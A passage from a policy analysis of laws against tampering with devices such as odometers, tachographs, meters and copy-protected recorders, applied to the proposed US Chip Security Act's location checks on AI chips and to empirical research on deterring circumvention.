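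The law allowed large penalties throughout, so Volkswagen's employees presumably thought they were unlikely to be caught. They had some reason to think so, because regulators always ran the same test and the car's software could detect it. European regulators have since added road tests, which are harder for software to recognize. An AI chip could cheat in a similar way if its firmware could recognize an inspection and behave correctly only during it.

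### Odometers

Chapter 327 of title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits resetting or disconnecting an odometer to change its mileage. It also prohibits selling or installing a device that makes an odometer give a false reading. A mechanic who can't preserve the mileage during a repair must set the odometer to zero and attach a notice to the door frame.

Offenders face civil fines and up to three years in prison. If the seller intended to defraud the buyer, the buyer can also sue for three times the loss or $10,000, whichever is greater. The buyer has more reason to sue than the maker of a smuggled AI chip does.

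A tool plugged into a car's diagnostic port can rewrite the mileage on a digital odometer, so odometer fraud has continued. Investigators rely mainly on paperwork. Sellers generally have to record the mileage when they transfer a car, except for older vehicles, and garages and inspection stations often record it too. If a car shows 90,000 miles at one sale and 50,000 at the next, somebody has probably changed the reading.

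The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, used records of this kind for a 2002 study. It searched a sample of vehicle histories for readings that fell over time, and estimated that 3.47% of cars had their odometers rolled back at some point in their first 11 years, or about 452,000 fraudulent sales a year. The method misses a rollback if nobody recorded the higher mileage first, and a clerk's typing mistake can look like fraud. Carfax, which sells vehicle histories and so has a commercial interest in the problem, estimated in 2023 that 2.1 million cars on American roads had false readings. That figure counts all affected cars rather than a year's sales, so the two estimates do not show a trend.

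### Tachographs

A tachograph records a lorry's speed and distance, and when its driver works and rests. EU rules generally limit driving to nine hours a day, so a false record lets a company deliver goods sooner and leaves a tired driver on the road. Regulation 165/2014 bans falsifying, hiding or destroying tachograph data, and bans carrying a device in the vehicle for that purpose. Drivers and transport companies can both be liable, and each member state sets its own penalties.

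A simple way to falsify tachograph records is to put a magnet on the sensor that measures the gearbox's movement. The tachograph then records the lorry as parked and the driver as resting while the lorry is moving. Approved workshops must inspect each tachograph at least every two years, but a driver can remove the magnet before the inspection. Roadside officers can compare the records with fuel receipts or toll data, which are harder for the driver to alter.

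Smart tachographs, compulsory in new lorries since June 2019, make that comparison partly automatic. They record the lorry's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A second version, required in new lorries since August 2023, also records border crossings. As a lorry passes, roadside equipment can read a radio message that reports sensor faults and attempted security breaches. The message helps officers choose which lorries to stop, but the regulation does not allow automatic fines based on it, so officers must find the evidence after stopping the lorry.

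The rate of tachograph fraud is hard to estimate. Member states report the offences their officers find, but officers concentrate on companies with bad records, which tends to make the rate among stopped lorries higher than the rate among all lorries. Officers also miss well-hidden devices, which lowers the reported rate. Random stops followed by a workshop examination would give a better estimate.

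### Electricity and gas meters

In Great Britain, the Electricity Act 1989 makes it an offence to alter a meter's reading or stop it registering properly, intentionally or through culpable negligence. The only penalty is a fine, but a person who dishonestly takes electricity can also be prosecuted under the Theft Act 1968 and imprisoned for up to five years. An energy company can disconnect the customer and bill them for its estimate of what they used, so it often has a remedy without going to court.

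Electricity companies used to depend on a meter reader noticing a broken seal or a bypass wire. A smart meter can send an alarm when someone opens its case, and the company can compare the electricity leaving a local transformer with the total on its customers' meters. If the transformer supplied 10,000 units and the meters recorded 8,500, some of the gap is heat lost in the wires and the rest may be theft. This narrows the search to one neighbourhood, where someone still has to inspect the houses.

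Smart meters also created a market for reprogramming. In 2010 the FBI investigated fraud in Puerto Rico, where it believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering meters for $300 to $1,000 per home. They needed only a laptop, an optical connector and software available online. The FBI reported that the utility might be losing as much as $400 million a year.

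Worldwide estimates start with the electricity that companies generate or buy, then subtract what they bill for and what engineers expect the wires to lose. Northeast Group, a market research firm, used loss figures of this kind to put the remainder at $96 billion a year in 2017. The remainder includes billing errors and electricity taken directly from power lines, as well as meter tampering. It measures money rather than the number of tampered meters, and a small error in the expected losses can change it a great deal.

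### What inspection can achieve

| Device | Who is liable | How inspectors check | Tampering that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions controls | Anyone who removes them, including the owner; makers, sellers and installers of defeat devices | Tests in some states; EPA investigations of sellers | 352,109 confirmed sales of delete tunes for pickups, 2009–2019 |
| US odometers | Anyone who changes the mileage; sellers and installers of devices that falsify it | Comparison of recorded readings | 3.47% of cars in their first 11 years (2002 estimate) |
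| EU tachographs | Drivers and transport companies | Workshop visits, roadside checks and remote signals | No reliable rate |
| Electricity meters | In Britain, anyone who interferes with the meter | Seals, alarms and comparison of supply with billing | $96 billion a year worldwide, including billing errors (2017 estimate) |

The four kinds of inspection can't be ranked from these figures, because one measures sales, another cars and a third money. Stricter inspection can also make tampering look more common, because inspectors find more of it. All four devices are subject to some inspection, so the table can't show what would happen without any.

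The cases suggest that inspectors are better at detecting tampering when they have a second measurement that the owner does not control. The Volkswagen researchers had their own analysers, a tachograph officer can use toll data, and an electricity company can measure supply at the transformer. A pickup's onboard diagnostic system is much weaker evidence because a delete tune rewrites it.

Belgium is a better test of inspection, because it changed its system for one device. Since late 2006, garages and inspection stations there have had to send every car's mileage to a central database called Car-Pass, and the seller of a used car must give the buyer a certificate showing the history. A dealer can still rewrite the odometer, but the buyer can see from the certificate that the reading is false. Before the scheme, estimates put fraud at tens of thousands of cases a year. Recorded fraud then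 fell to well under 1% of domestic sales, though the exact size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier estimates were rough. Imported cars remain a weak point, because Belgium often cannot get their earlier readings from abroad.

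## Laws that require devices to contain a technical control

A tampering ban protects a control only if the device has one. Belgium can police odometers because every car maker fits them, and other laws make manufacturers fit tachographs and emissions controls. Console makers add locks voluntarily because they profit from them. But a company that gains nothing from a restriction may leave it out, so its customers have nothing to circumvent. In the condition B > C + pF, C falls to the extra cost of an unrestricted device, and pF falls to zero because buying one is legal.

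Congress included what lawyers call a "no mandate" clause in section 1201. Under it, makers of consumer electronics, telecommunications equipment and computers need not design their products to respond to any particular copy control, as long as the products are not themselves circumvention tools. A recorder that ignores a "do not copy" mark is therefore usually legal.

A *mandate* requires manufacturers or sellers to include the control. It has to define the products it covers, because buyers will switch to any similar product outside the definition. It also needs a standard, preferably one that specifies how hard the control must be to break. The later the deadline, the more unrestricted devices people can buy before it. Somebody has to certify that a control meets the standard, and the law has to specify who is liable if the control is missing or later fails.

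### Three mandates for recorders and televisions

American regulators and legislators had tried this three times by 2003:

| | Audio Home Recording Act (1992) | Section 1201(k) (1998) | Broadcast flag rule (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Consumer digital audio recorders | Analogue video cassette recorders and some camcorders | Digital television receivers |
| Standard | Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent | Response to a signal that spoils copies | Recognition of the flag, plus approved protection for flagged programmes |
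| Deadline | Immediate | April 2000 for most new recorders | July 2005 |
| Certifier | Commerce Department, for alternative systems | None | Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for protection technologies |
| Who is liable | Makers, importers and distributors | Makers, importers and sellers | Makers, importers and sellers |

Record companies feared digital tape because even a copy of a copy sounds exactly like the original. The Audio Home Recording Act required digital recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System, which marked each copy of a commercial disc and blocked recorders from copying anything with that mark. Owners could still make as many copies as they liked from the original. The Act also banned devices and services designed mainly to defeat the system, with damages of up to $2,500 per device. In return, it protected consumers from lawsuits over noncommercial copying.

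The system worked on the recorders that contained it, but few people bought them. The Act covered machines designed or marketed mainly for copying music, which left out ordinary computers. In 1998 the record industry sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond the next year because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, and a drive that also holds programs and data is not a "digital musical recording" under the Act. The judges recognized that this let people avoid the Act by passing music through a computer, but thought Congress had written it that way.

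Section 1201(k) was a more modest mandate, which required video recorders to respond to a form of copy protection that already worked on most of them. A video recorder contains a circuit called automatic gain control, which adjusts the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision, a Californian company, had found that pulses hidden in a film's signal made the circuit measure that strength incorrectly, so the recorder produced a dim and unstable copy. A television still showed the original normally. Congress also barred film companies from using the pulses to stop people recording ordinary broadcasts.

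A viewer could still remove the pulses by putting a box between the player and the recorder. Section 1201's trafficking ban applied to such boxes, and in 2006 a federal judge in New York issued a preliminary order against Sima Products, which sold them. The mandate and the ban therefore worked together, but only for analogue cassettes, and viewers were already moving to digital recorders and computers. The mandate remained in force after the last known manufacturer of VHS recorders stopped making them in 2016.

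The *broadcast flag* was a marker that a television station could add to a digital programme to restrict its redistribution over the internet. Stations had to send the programme unencrypted so that existing televisions could show it, which meant a receiver could defeat the flag by ignoring it. The FCC therefore ordered manufacturers to make new receivers recognise the flag. Its standard required protection that would stop an ordinary user with generally available tools, which implies that the agency did not expect to stop experts.

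The D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's broadcast flag rule in *American Library Association v. FCC* on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the compliance deadline. Judge Harry Edwards held that Congress had given the FCC authority over equipment only while it was receiving a broadcast, but the flag controlled what a television did with a programme afterwards. He did not rule on whether the flag was good policy. Congress never granted the FCC that authority, and the FCC removed the rule from its books in 2011.

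### The Chip Security Act as introduced

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department the kind of explicit authority the FCC lacked. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025 with Foster and six other members of both parties. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exported or transferred them within a foreign country. Commerce could choose any technique that was feasible when the Act became law.

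Companies with an export licence, or another authorization to export, would also have to report promptly to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The duty would apply if they obtained credible information that a chip:

- was somewhere other than the location in the licence application;
- had gone to a different user;
- had been the target of tampering or attempted tampering, including attempts to fool location verification.

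This duty depends on what the licence holder knows. A chip seller that never checks on its customers will rarely obtain credible information about them, and it may prefer not to check if it could lose a large buyer as a result. Location verification would make it harder for the seller to remain ignorant, because the seller or BIS would see when a chip stopped responding.

The 2025 text also directed Commerce to spend a year studying stronger restrictions, namely ways to verify what computations a chip was running and to change how illegally acquired chips work. Those changes could include slowing the chips down or shutting them off. If Commerce judged any of these methods appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years.

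### What later drafts changed

In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the Act to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the Act did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a rewritten version on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters cited smuggling prosecutions and a congressional report that concluded the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

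Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the next defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lets Commerce accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from a reliable company that it can account for all the chips;
- signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server;
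- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A chip security mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept an inspector with a list of serial numbers as the mechanism. It could also set different requirements for different countries and companies, so that a little-known reseller might have to run signal checks while a large American cloud company only signed statements. To rely on statements, the American company would have to certify that it kept secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

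The June draft sets no minimum strength for any of these methods. "Significant confidence" is vaguer than the FCC's ordinary-user test because it doesn't specify which attackers a mechanism must resist. The draft does require Commerce to estimate, within two years, the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, which is C in the condition for circumvention. A published estimate would show whether the checks could stop a smuggling ring, a large company or a government. But Commerce would have to write its first rules before completing the estimate.

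The draft also narrows what Commerce must demand. The Act could not be read as directing Commerce to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. A *kill switch* disables a chip remotely, and *geofencing* stops it working outside a permitted area. The draft drops the 2025 plan to study changing how illegally acquired chips work. However, it doesn't expressly forbid kill switches, and it preserves Commerce's other powers over exports.

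Two exclusions could matter more in practice. The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips there that have no location check and export them illegally. A chip maker might prevent this by installing the same firmware on every chip, but the June draft would not require it. The draft also excludes chips that makers did not design or market for data centres. A buyer could assemble a large computer from gaming processors, although these usually have less memory and slower connections. Music fans avoided the Audio Home Recording Act in a similar way, by using general-purpose computers.

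The timetable also became longer. Commerce would have a year, instead of 180 days, to impose the first requirements. It could take two years to assess improvements and another two to require them, and it would no longer have to require them at all. If the Act became law in December 2026, better mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. By then, chip makers would probably have sold several new generations of chips.

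In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects to these delays and argues that "periodic" audits could give operators time to hide evidence. An operator with missing chips might borrow others to fill the empty racks. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this in its rules, and inspectors could compare serial numbers with the exporter's records. The bill permits Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but Rehman thinks it should require Commerce to do so.

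The June draft lets Commerce waive any requirement after finding that the requirement would unduly burden American competitiveness and would not serve national security. Commerce would also have to find that its existing export powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but would not need congressional approval.

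### Whether tampering would be an offence

Companies may have to report tampering under the June draft, but the draft does not make tampering an offence in itself. Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still outside a prohibited country, after the company has had reasonable time to check or repair it. The duty could cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism.

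The reporting duty in the June draft is stronger than the one in the 2025 text because a chip that stops communicating could trigger a report even if nobody has credible information about where it went. A seller would therefore gain less by not checking where its chips are. But the duty is also weaker, because the June draft lets Commerce choose whether to create it. The 2025 text and the committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to do so. The 2025 text also specified that licence holders must report, whereas the June draft requires Commerce to consult the public about who should.

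Neither the 2025 text nor the June draft bans selling circumvention tools. Someone who sold software for faking a chip's location would not violate any express prohibition in either version, though prosecutors might charge the seller with helping a customer evade export controls. The Audio Home Recording Act, by contrast, banned circumvention tools in the same section that required the copy control.

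The U.S. House of Representatives draft has an enforcement clause that the 2025 text lacked. Anyone who violated the section, or a rule or licence issued under it, would violate the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that failed to make a required report could therefore face export-control penalties. An owner who switched off the location check might not face them, because the duty to have a mechanism applies only when someone exports or transfers the chip.

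Commerce could probably solve this problem without another vote in Congress. It could require buyers to keep the mechanism working as a condition of each export licence, so that disabling it would breach the licence. It could also ban disabling the mechanism directly in its final rule, although a company might challenge the department's authority to do so. A separate offence matters more if an owner disables the mechanism before moving anything, or if a supplier sells tools for disabling it to many owners. It matters less if the owner is hiding a diversion, because moving the chip without permission is already illegal.

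The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, examined the committee's version of the bill in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It predicted that Commerce would deny more export licences, which would expose more people to penalties for violating export law. But it expected "very few" additional people and companies to be affected, and less than $500,000 in extra revenue from penalties over ten years. CBO also estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

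CBO was estimating the effect on the federal budget, not on smuggling, and a mandate that deterred every smuggler would also produce few penalties. Still, ten employees would have to write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress, which would leave them limited time to investigate failed location checks on hundreds of thousands of chips.

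### From committee vote to defence bill

In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang gave supporters another chance to pass the bill. It concerned his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), members of Congress began circulating revised versions of several chip bills to attach to the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

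On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the defence bill. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the three measures had "minimal changes" and that the text would probably appear within days. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it had done every year for half a century.

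Negotiators had not released the final wording when Eastland reported the agreement, so it was still unsettled on 3 December whether tampering itself would become an offence. If the changes to the June draft really were minimal, tampering would only have to be reported, and only if Commerce chose to require reports. Both the June draft and the agreement Eastland described would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might comply without adding anything to its chips.

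### Industry's objections and Nvidia's tracking software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection applies mainly to signal checks, since companies have long carried out audits and inventories, which the committee's version of the bill also accepted. A rudimentary signal-check system already existed, but no regulator had used one on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might try to deceive it.

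Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him chip tracking is feasible. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls their reaction during technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". He says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Foster is one of the bill's sponsors, so his recollection alone is not strong evidence.

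Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence. Nvidia describes it as a service for monitoring data-centre chips. A small program on each server sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, which also uses cryptographic checks to verify the chips' integrity. The service helps operators manage their equipment as well as track it, so an honest company has some reason to run it even if the law doesn't require it. Nvidia provides it free, according to Martin.

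The service was optional when Nvidia first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement to specialist AI cloud companies elsewhere outside the United States. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

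The announcement is strong evidence that tracking is feasible when operators cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it is feasible when they don't. The monitoring program runs on the customer's server, so a dishonest customer could presumably remove it or block its messages. Nvidia would notice the missing reports, but someone would have to find out whether the chips had moved or the network had failed. The requirement is also a company policy rather than a law, so Nvidia could drop it if customers complained, and it does not cover every type of overseas buyer. A legal mandate would also bind Nvidia's competitors and let BIS punish companies that failed to comply.

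Nvidia has also warned that built-in controls could make chips less secure. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit kill switches and secret access. The argument is strongest against a remote shutdown command, because an attacker who obtained the command's key could disable every chip that obeyed it. An attacker who stole the key used for a location check could impersonate a chip but not switch it off.

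The June draft reflects this concern. It excludes kill switches from what Commerce must require, provides that the Act should not be read as an instruction to "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and directs Commerce to prioritize reducing security and confidentiality risks when it considers stronger mechanisms. Even a simple location check would carry some risk. Firmware can contain mistakes, and if Commerce kept the record that the draft permits, a spy could steal it and learn where American companies' customers had installed their most advanced chips.

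## What studies show about deterring individuals and firms

A law has deterred circumvention if people break fewer restrictions than they would have without it. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the law, so they estimate it, usually by looking at a similar place where the law did not change.

Counts of prosecutions and seizures can't provide that estimate. Customs agents might seize more modchips because more people are selling them or because more agents are looking for them. A year with few prosecutions might mean that people are obeying the law or that nobody is enforcing it. Industry loss figures can't provide the estimate either. Cablefax's *Confessions of a Cable Thief* cites an industry survey that put American losses from cable theft at more than $6.5 billion a year. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how much more people would have stolen if stealing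 had been legal.

Economists often estimate a law's effect using *difference-in-differences*. If music sales rise by 30% in a country with a new law and by 10% in similar countries without one, they attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the law. The method works only if sales in all the countries would have grown at the same rate without the law. The best studies of this kind are about file-sharing, so they measure copyright infringement rather than the breaking of hardware restrictions.

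### File-sharing laws in Sweden and France

On 1 April 2009, a new Swedish law allowed copyright owners to ask a court for the name of an internet customer whose connection had been used for piracy. The law raised p, the chance of punishment, in the condition for circumvention, B > C + pF. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform that year. They estimated that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% during its first six months. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak.

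The quarterly figures come from an earlier version, Adermon and Liang's *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010). Traffic was 22.5% below the expected level in the first quarter after the reform and 14.3% below it in the second. By the third quarter, the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. Adermon and Liang assumed piracy had made up half of all traffic, which implies that piracy fell by about 37% over the first six months. Meanwhile, copyright owners had filed only a few requests for names, internet companies had appealed, and nobody had been convicted. The paper suggests that file-sharers may have reconsidered their initial fears.

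Piracy may not have recovered fully even though traffic did, because Swedes may have moved to legal streaming services such as Spotify, which also use bandwidth. Sales of digital music kept growing after traffic returned to normal. The law also took effect during the heavily publicized trial of the operators of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site based in Sweden, and the trial may have frightened some people by itself.

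France's law, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it, gave file-sharers two warnings. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend their internet access for up to a month. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. They estimated that the law raised French sales by 22–25%.

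French sales rose relative to those in the other countries in spring 2009, when Parliament was debating the law and the press was covering it heavily. The agency sent its first warnings in September 2010 and had imposed no penalties by May 2011, when the data ended. If the estimate is right, people reacted to publicity about the penalties before anyone had received one. The gap may have narrowed towards the end of the period, but the data were too noisy to tell.

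The French result warrants caution. The paper discloses that the four biggest record companies supplied the data and that their international trade body paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) suggested that the spread of the iPhone could explain the rise in iTunes sales. Danaher and his colleagues had a partial answer. Sales rose by about 30% in rap and hip hop, which people pirate heavily, but by only 7% in a group that included classical and jazz. However, neither estimate was precise enough to rule out chance.

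The study also measured purchases rather than piracy. Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed French internet users in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* and found that the law had no substantial deterrent effect. Some of the better-informed pirates had switched to download methods that the agency did not monitor. Both studies could be right if the law persuaded casual users to buy music while committed pirates changed their methods.

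Piracy fell when American record companies raised the perceived risk by announcing in 2003 that they would sue file-sharers. It rose again after they lowered that risk by saying they would pursue only major offenders, according to research that Adermon and Liang summarize. Plenty of pirated music was still available even after the lawsuits.

Another way to reduce piracy is to remove the supplier. In January 2012, the US government shut down Megaupload, a site that stored large numbers of pirated films. Economists who compared countries where the site had been more and less popular estimated that the closure increased revenue from digital films by 6–10%. The closure raised C, the cost of getting a film illegally, because viewers had to find another source. It did not make them more likely to be punished.

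File-sharers are easier to detect than people who break hardware restrictions at home, because they reveal their IP addresses to strangers, including investigators. A law that deters file-sharers might therefore deter hardware owners much less. Shutting down a supplier could have more effect on these owners, since most depend on one for parts or tools.

### Evidence from cable boxes

The evidence on hardware is mostly anecdotal. In the early 1990s, a cable company in Oxnard, California, offered viewers a T-shirt about half an hour before a pay-per-view boxing match. It had not yet unscrambled the channel for paying customers, so only people with illegal boxes could see the offer. More than 150 of them called, and the company sent workers to their homes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fight Against Crime*, the sting identified thieves efficiently but did little to reduce cable theft.

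Routine inspection may have worked better. Cablefax's *Crime Does Pay* credits a security manager at the cable company Cox with halving cable theft in New Orleans in five years. Cox sent auditors to check its lines for illegal connections. The claim doesn't include a comparison with another city, and it covers people who spliced into a cable as well as those who bought descramblers.

In Erie, another cable operator sued individual customers and converted some of them into subscribers. Those converted in one year brought in an extra $48,000 and a later group brought in $56,000, but the company saw no clear increase in pay-per-view sales, according to Next TV's *Piracy Crackdown Lifts Erie System*. People who had been watching boxing matches for free apparently did not start paying for them. A crackdown can therefore reduce theft by more than the increase in sales suggests.

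Many viewers already knew they were breaking the law. In a trade survey of 706 consumers reported in Next TV's *CTAM*, 78% called cable theft a crime, but 36% said they did not care about it.

No published study appears to have used a comparison group to measure whether anti-circumvention law reduced modchip use or phone jailbreaking. The same is true of bans on emissions tampering. EPA's estimate for diesel pickups counts tampering under the ban, so it cannot show how much there would have been without it. The Justice Department's January 2026 decision to stop bringing criminal tampering charges could make a better study possible, because researchers could compare states that prosecute tampering under their own laws with states that relied on federal prosecutors.

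### The court record under section 1201

Asay (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, tried to collect every American court opinion that applied section 1201. A search of the legal database Westlaw in January 2022 found 337 cases. Of these, 205 applied the section, and they contained 209 opinions, or about nine a year. By comparison, courts issued 347 opinions on fair use alone between 1998 and early 2017.

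Asay considers several possible reasons for the small number of court opinions on section 1201. The law may deter people, but defendants may also settle before a judge writes an opinion. The Librarian of Congress has exempted some activities, and few people know how to break a digital lock. Music companies also stopped encrypting most downloads, so customers had no lock to break on those files. The number of opinions can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

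The study is more informative about what happens after a lawsuit is filed. Plaintiffs won in 69% of the opinions, although Asay's count of wins includes rulings that only allowed a case to continue. Individuals were defendants in 57% of the opinions. About 22% involved a request for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond, compared with about 5% in studies of other copyright cases. Plaintiffs won only about half the time outside the Ninth Circuit when defaults are excluded.

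A violator's chance of punishment is the chance of being sued multiplied by the chance of then losing. Asay's figures help estimate the second number but don't measure the first, because nobody knows how many people have broken a lock or sold a tool. If plaintiffs won 69% of their cases but sued only one in 1,000 violators, a violator's chance of being sued and losing would be about 0.07%.

Penalties also vary enormously in size. One court awarded more than $215 million against a company and its founder. In another case, the classified-advertising site Craigslist asked for between $575 million and $7.2 billion, and the judge awarded about $1 million. A person deciding whether to sell a tool would find it very hard to estimate what a lawsuit might cost.

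### Certainty and severity

In the condition for circumvention, a 10% chance of a £1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a £10,000 fine both have an expected penalty of £100, but criminologists have found that people do not treat them as equal. Paternoster and Iovanni (1986) noted that earlier research did not consistently support the idea that people commit fewer crimes when they expect harsher punishment. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, later concluded from a much larger body of research that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Much of this research concerns ordinary crime and long prison terms, so it may not apply exactly to copyright damages or fines.

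Harsher penalties do deter people when they know the odds of being caught. In *Theft and Deterrence*, the economists Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser let students secretly take real money from one another, and varied both the chance of being caught (p) and the penalty (F). The students stole less when either increased. Raising the chance of being caught also had more effect when the penalty was large, much as multiplying p by F would predict. Outside the laboratory, few people know the maximum sentence for selling a modchip, and even fewer know how often courts impose it.

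A warning can change what people believe about their own risk. Economists in Austria had letters sent to households that seemed to be avoiding the television licence fee. Every type of letter led more people to pay. Warning of a high risk of detection worked better than the basic letter, but appealing to morality did not.

*Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding* reports a randomized trial at four insurance companies, in which policyholders who received a letter about the penalties for fraud exaggerated their claims less. The trial was needed because most earlier studies of deterring economic crime were not experiments.

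Both kinds of letter told recipients that someone was paying attention to them. DirecTV's letters to buyers of piracy equipment did too, but DirecTV kept no comparison group. The operator of an AI chip might react similarly if BIS asked why the chip had stopped responding to location checks, provided that BIS followed up when it got no reply.

### Fines, inspections and personal liability for firms

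Firms are better placed than individuals to compare costs and benefits, since many employ lawyers to do it. The best evidence on deterring firms comes from workplace safety and pollution, where regulators know which sites to inspect.

California's workplace safety regulator randomly selects some of the workplaces it inspects in high-risk industries. A 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces inspected this way with similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Because the selection was random, the inspections are by far the most likely cause.

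Fining one firm can deter others. A 2005 study by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined, apparently because they concluded that the regulator had become tougher. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

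Evidence about personal liability is much weaker. Researchers have mostly asked managers what they would do in hypothetical cases, and people may not know or admit how they would behave. The threat of prison should deter a manager more than a fine that shareholders pay, but only if the manager expects to be caught. Volkswagen employees deceived regulators for years even though they risked prison.

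A mill also differs from a chip smuggler in that it can't move, needs permits, and has owners who expect to be in business next year. An established cloud company is similar in these respects and might respond similarly to inspections and fines. A shell company set up to buy one shipment of chips has no reputation to protect and may have closed before an inspector arrives.

### Research and repair

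Deterrence does harm if it also discourages useful work. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that found weaknesses in technology for protecting music. The American record industry's trade association and the technology's developer threatened to sue under section 1201 if he published. Felten asked a court to declare that he had a right to publish, and the association and the developer then said they did not intend to sue. The court dismissed his case, so it never decided whether the threat had any legal basis. Asay thinks the backlash may have made the music industry more reluctant to use section 1201.

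Also in 2001, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said that he had broken Intel's video-protection system, but he would not publish his results because he feared prosecution when he visited the United States. The system remained insecure, and its master key leaked in 2010. Ferguson's silence may have deprived its users of an early warning.

Repair is harder to study because nobody records the repairs that mechanics decide not to attempt. The clearest sign of a problem is that people keep requesting exemptions. In 2024, for example, the Librarian of Congress allowed owners to break the software locks on commercial food-preparation equipment for repairs, after a campaign about broken ice-cream machines at McDonald's. The exemption shows that the Librarian thought the law was hindering lawful repairs, but not how many machines stayed broken.

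Copyright owners reply that the exemptions already cover legitimate needs. The Librarian of Congress has allowed good-faith security research since 2016 and has exempted many kinds of repair. App developers have told Congress that they depend on section 1201 to protect their products. Console makers also argue that a tool for repairing a console can let it play pirated games. The Librarian partly accepted this argument in 2021 by exempting console repairs only for replacing a disc drive and requiring the owner to restore the lock afterwards.

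The reply is less convincing for people who need to buy a tool, since the Librarian's exemptions don't cover selling one. Research also matters to the regulator. If a similar law made engineers reluctant to test the restrictions on AI chips, Commerce might learn about a flaw only after smugglers had used it.

### How much confidence the findings deserve

| Finding | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
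| **Individuals** | | |
| A publicized increase in the risk of being caught reduces file-sharing for several months | Moderate to high | The Swedish study has a good comparison group, but the French evidence conflicts |
| The effect lasts without visible enforcement | Low | It faded in Sweden, and the French data cannot settle the question |
| A greater chance of being caught deters more than a harsher penalty | High for crime in general, moderate for circumvention | Almost none of the research concerns digital locks |
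| Anti-circumvention laws stop owners breaking their own hardware | Very low | No study has a comparison group |
| **Firms** | | |
| Inspections and fines improve compliance at known sites | High | The Californian inspections were random, and the study of mills also points this way |
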